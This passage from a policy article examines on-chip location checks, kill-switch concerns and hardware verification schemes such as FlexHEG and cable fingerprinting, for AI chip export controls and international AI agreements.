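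The standard is therefore appropriate for states but stricter than necessary for small smugglers, whom a high fixed cost may deter. It is also incomplete, because a design that cost $10 per chip to defeat would meet it without protecting the chips. It would be better to compare the average cost of the attack per chip with the value of the diverted chip.

Ping-based verification is fairly resistant to key extraction. James Petrie told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the chip itself and is very small and difficult to remove. An attacker who had to extract keys one at a time would have to repeat the work for every chip. Exploiting a flaw in firmware that all the chips share would take much less effort.

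A smuggler can also simply leave the chip disconnected. Supporters of location checks accept this because a missing reply is supposed to start an investigation, but by then the company that bought the chip may be gone. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described to Transformer how shell companies in third countries import chips legally, relabel them and send them to China before disappearing. A missing reply could still lead investigators to the distributor that sold the chip and help them stop the next sale. It would be much more useful against a company that stays in business and keeps ordering.

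Rohlf's last objection is that HEMs offer "no protection at all" unless every chip above the performance threshold has one, since an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs. That goes too far, because if smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, reducing smuggling would matter even though China would keep the other two thirds.

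Supporters generally reply to Rohlf that an imperfect check can still help. According to AI Frontiers, early warnings would let BIS direct its few investigators better and raise the risk for smugglers. This argument is convincing as long as the checks only add to existing controls. But supporters also promise that verification will allow more exports. If a check replaced a control, it would carry the same risk as RAND's exemption, and Rohlf's demand for near perfection would be much more reasonable.

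### Backdoors, kill switches and China's questions

The dispute over privacy became public in the summer of 2025, before any location requirement was law. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a chip the US had recently approved for export to China. Nvidia responded with a post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

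Reber's post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denied that the company's chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets somebody disable it remotely. Reber mainly argues that a built-in control gives every attacker the same target. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres, so a stolen shut-off key could be used to harm systems that have nothing to do with chip smuggling.

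Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. It encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them using copies of the keys held by a third party. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government eventually abandoned the programme.

The Clipper Chip is a good argument against kill switches but a poor one against pings. It was designed to let officials read private messages, whereas a ping carries no information about what a chip is computing and gives the landmark server no control over it. Reber also distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that the user controls, and the Center for AI Safety quotes that distinction in defence of location checks. The distinction doesn't fully support them, because the owner of an exported chip could hardly treat a legally required check as optional.

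A ping is also an imprecise way to spy on anyone. The Center for AI Safety estimates its precision at about 50 miles (80 km), which is optimistic for many sites because the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security.

Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking in its H20 chips, although the company says its chips have no such feature. The summons supports chipmakers on one point, since it suggests that proposals alone can damage trust. In Transformer's reading, Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as the same problem because either could make overseas customers suspicious and threaten its market share. But defeating the bill would not necessarily restore trust, because Beijing was suspicious when the bill was only a proposal and has its own interests in steering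 Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

### Surveillance and disabling in the bill's text

The ping reveals less than the records that companies or the government might keep. The Center for AI Safety says that location data would stay with companies unless they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering to report. Huizenga's June text goes further and would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require designers, sellers, exporters and others in the supply chain to supply the information.

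A list of which organisations hold how many AI chips, and where, would be valuable commercial intelligence. It would also raise sovereignty concerns for foreign governments building their own data centres, particularly since the requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. A foreign buyer could reasonably object to the list even if every ping were harmless. The text requires Commerce to propose how its rules can work in countries with data privacy or localisation laws, but it does not resolve the conflict with those laws.

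Supporters overstate the bill's limits on remote shut-off. The Center for AI Safety writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, such as kill switches and geofencing. Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered it to impose a kill switch, but the clause does not prohibit the department from doing so, and the same list preserves its other enforcement powers.

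The text also provides for stronger mechanisms later. Within two years Commerce must assess possible enhancements, including methods for preventing "unauthorized use", and it may then require the ones it finds appropriate. Commerce would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but a mechanism that prevents unauthorised use seems much closer to disabling a chip than to reporting its location. A court might read the clause on kill switches as prohibiting such a mechanism, though the wording is open to dispute.

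Foster's plans are the best evidence that the scope could grow. His original proposal in May 2025 covered both tracking chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking. Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and a check to confirm the licence before a chip could connect. This requirement would be close to RAND's offline licensing, except that it would be compulsory.

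Foster has announced the plan, and Congress would have to vote on it, so it does not make a location check a secret kill switch. But a working system of chip identities, signed replies and compulsory updates would make licensing easier to add, and a foreign customer deciding what to buy for the next five years has good reason to consider that.

### Where the sides part

Few of the critics' best points depend on pings being impossible, and supporters can defend pings without claiming they are unbeatable. The harder disagreement is therefore over whether imperfect enforcement is worth its drawbacks, which depends partly on how much smuggling BIS already catches and partly on how badly the US government wants to keep chips from China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the government cares about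 restricting China's access. Now that the government permits H200 sales there, the case for checking rests mostly on the newer chips it still withholds.

The other disagreement is over whether a duty to report a chip's location would lead to further controls. Better engineering cannot settle this, because critics fear what a later Congress or Commerce Department might add. Congress could help by replacing the clause on kill switches with an outright ban on requiring them. Supporters who say the bill already forbids them should have little reason to object. Foster presumably would object, because he wants chips to need a licence to run.

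## Whether chips could verify an international agreement

When the United States enforces its own export controls, only the United States has to trust the chip. BIS can ask the American designers for documentation and decide how much cheating to tolerate. An agreement between rival states would need a mechanism that both sides trusted. China would have to believe that an American-designed chip had no hidden way to spy on its data centres or shut them down, and the US would have to believe reports from chips that China owned, could take apart and might have designed.

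So far there is little to verify. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published the same month by a group that included Chinese and Western researchers, sets out ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments and cautions that the mechanisms "vary in maturity".

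*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips, including pings, could later help monitor an international agreement. But a ping shows only where a chip is, and verifying a limit on training also requires evidence of what the chip has computed.

### One report, step by step

O'Gara and colleagues are optimistic that chips could verify an international agreement. They propose that chips produce signed measurements of their own activity, so that a developer could prove how much computation a training run used without handing over the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine the measurements from many chips.

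Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and a developer declares a 90-day run on 10,000 chips like the one in the licensing example. The report would come together as follows:

1. Before the run, each chip generates a pair of signing keys, and the inspector records the public one.
2. During the run, a meter on the chip counts operations, or something that closely tracks them.
3. The chip signs its count, about 3.1×10^21 operations.
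4. Secured processors attach these signed counts, called receipts, to the intermediate results that the chips exchange. They then add up the receipts behind the finished model: 10,000 × 3.1×10^21 = 3.1×10^25.
5. A processor signs one statement, that the model took less than 10^26 operations, and the inspector receives only that.

The inspector learns that the declared run stayed under the limit. The developer keeps the exact total, the training data, the code and the model private. The inspector does not learn whether the model is dangerous, or whether the developer trained a larger one without declaring it.

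The developer has to account for all of its computing capacity to rule out a secret second run. If the site has 20,000 chips and the receipts cover only half of the computation those chips could have done in 90 days, the inspector will want to know how the developer used the rest.

This works only if the inspector knows which chips belong to the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, so that an unlisted chip could not join without a key. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt its link to the host computer, but chips like it would probably need extra hardware to encrypt the faster direct links between chips.

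A developer could seriously undermine such a scheme by tampering with only a handful of chips. Those chips could pass averaged training updates between clusters that appear to be separate, while every other chip reports accurately.

### A processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would put this accounting in a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. If somebody broke in, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

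The parties could change the rules after the chips were installed. A new rule would arrive as a firmware update, valid only if signed by an agreed group of states. The processor could block the chip if its owner failed to install an update every three months or so. An agreement might begin with a cap on training and later add a compulsory safety test without requiring new hardware.

The proposal has become less ambitious since its first version. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, required that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check". It forecast convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and said flexHEG would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. Eight months later, Petrie and colleagues judged the original vision probably infeasible, because a chip cannot detect malicious intent and nobody could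 justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely used. Early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, which require a registry of where the devices are. Petrie and colleagues also made automatic enforcement optional, partly because states might see binding rules inside their own chips as a violation of sovereignty. These concessions are sensible, but they give up much of the proposal's original appeal, which was that it would make human inspections unnecessary.

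*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals might come to trust the same device. They could design it together from scratch and require each other to justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors gave matching outputs. A bloc could not then fake a report through a backdoor in one processor, but it might still be able to lock the other side's chips by making its own processor give a wrong output.

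Manufacturing is another opportunity to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If *n* devices are compromised, the chance of picking at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

That gives 63% for a batch of 1,000 compromised devices but less than 10% for a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against large-scale secret training, which needs many compromised chips, but a poor one against theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

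### Six layers of verification

Some of the doubts about on-chip verification come from Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim, who both worked on RAND's 2024 paper and also co-wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). They and their colleagues agree that on-chip checks would offer the most direct view of a computation, because every other method has to infer from outside what the chip did. But they find that these checks face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges".

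The record of existing security hardware is one reason to doubt that chips could verify an international agreement. In 2020, researchers including a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in confidential computing and related technologies from Intel and AMD. Chipmakers also have a commercial incentive to put speed ahead of security, and on-chip verification requires both in the same product.

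Repairs are the other major difficulty, because fixing a hardware flaw usually requires replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They therefore treat on-chip security as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The other five are:

- network taps, which record data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, which measure things like power use and show whether the declared work explains it;
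- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with the network taps because the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. Separate devices can be simpler than an AI chip, both sides can vet them, and some could be fitted to chips already in use. These devices are not ready either, and Baker and colleagues expect that it will still be possible to circumvent both on-chip and off-chip checks until there is substantial further research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

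Several layers of verification are harder to evade than one because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the cheat would escape one time in eight. The layers would be less useful if they shared a weakness, such as failing to cover a secret data centre.

### Readiness and evidence of tampering

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to use. The list includes legal and administrative measures, such as export controls, as well as changes to chips.

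| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires research and development | Computation meters on chips, FlexHEG reports, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Limits on connections built into chips, training runs that need several parties' signatures to start |

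Physical inspection is the only verification method that Ansari rates as fully deployable. The mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. The third row covers ideas without working prototypes, so the public evidence suggests that the FlexHEG memo's 2025 target was missed. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, China is building its own chip industry, and the few companies that could now put a mechanism into nearly every advanced chip may lose that position.

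Ansari argues that a treaty should aim to make a state's tampering leave traces that inspectors can find, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. On this view, the chips do not have to be tamper-proof. Commercial cheats mostly attack software, and existing protections can in principle handle them. Better-funded groups can attack individual chips physically. A state can also edit a chip's circuits in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive.

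A treaty gives governments a reason to avoid being caught cheating, because the other side can respond by abandoning its own restraint. Tamper evidence therefore works better for a treaty than for export control. Inspectors must still reach the chips before a forbidden training run has finished. Tamper evidence also does little against a backdoor added during design or manufacture, which Ansari considers a more serious attack for states. Such a backdoor would affect a whole production run without breaking any seals.

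### Chips that nobody declares

Even perfectly secure chips would not reveal existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared existing chips. They conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first of these to become impractical as the computation needed for a violation shrinks.

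Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's data, in which facilities identified from public sources hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so the other 85% are not all hidden. It could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, though not necessarily to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

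Small data centres are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. A facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

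This matters because some proposed limits are very low. The strictest of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At the speed used in the earlier examples, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4×10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore break the agreement in a month, though it would need nearly eight years to exceed a limit of 10^26.

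On-chip mechanisms can do very little about undeclared chips that already exist. An inspector receives a signed report only if the chip has the mechanism and its owner is willing to pass the report on. An inspector who doesn't know that a chip exists will not notice that its report is missing. Someone hiding older chips also would not install a firmware update that added a meter.

Verification looks more promising for future chips. If every new chip needed a licence to run, and the lock could withstand tampering, a hidden cluster of these chips would stop working when its licences ran out. Such a rule would be easier to enforce because few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would then mainly have to find older chips, but these could remain a threat for years because better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to violate the agreement.

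The threshold of 10,000 H100s is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also could not rule out deliberately concealed facilities with as many as 100,000 H100s.

### Inside the chip or outside it

Researchers are trying to find ways to verify declared data centres without a trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. A device computes a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector gets only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. Later the inspector picks hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work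 to check whether it produces the same results.

Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let each side watch what the other's equipment is sending, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The proposal is still a design, and its weakness differs from that of an on-chip meter. It would make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building through the cables, but it would not stop the computation itself. Guards or cameras would have to make sure that nobody got the results out another way, and it is still difficult to rerun AI workloads exactly.

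The hopeful and doubtful cases differ over whether anyone can make a chip secure enough for a rival to trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique for vetting a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Combining several techniques might, but nobody has shown this for an AI chip in the hands of a hostile state. Until somebody does, verification has to rely mostly on checks from outside the chip. Governments would then have to accept foreign inspectors and monitoring equipment around their most valuable data centres, the intrusion that on-chip verification was supposed to avoid. External equipment would be easier to fix, though, because replacing a faulty network tap is much easier than replacing four million faulty chips.
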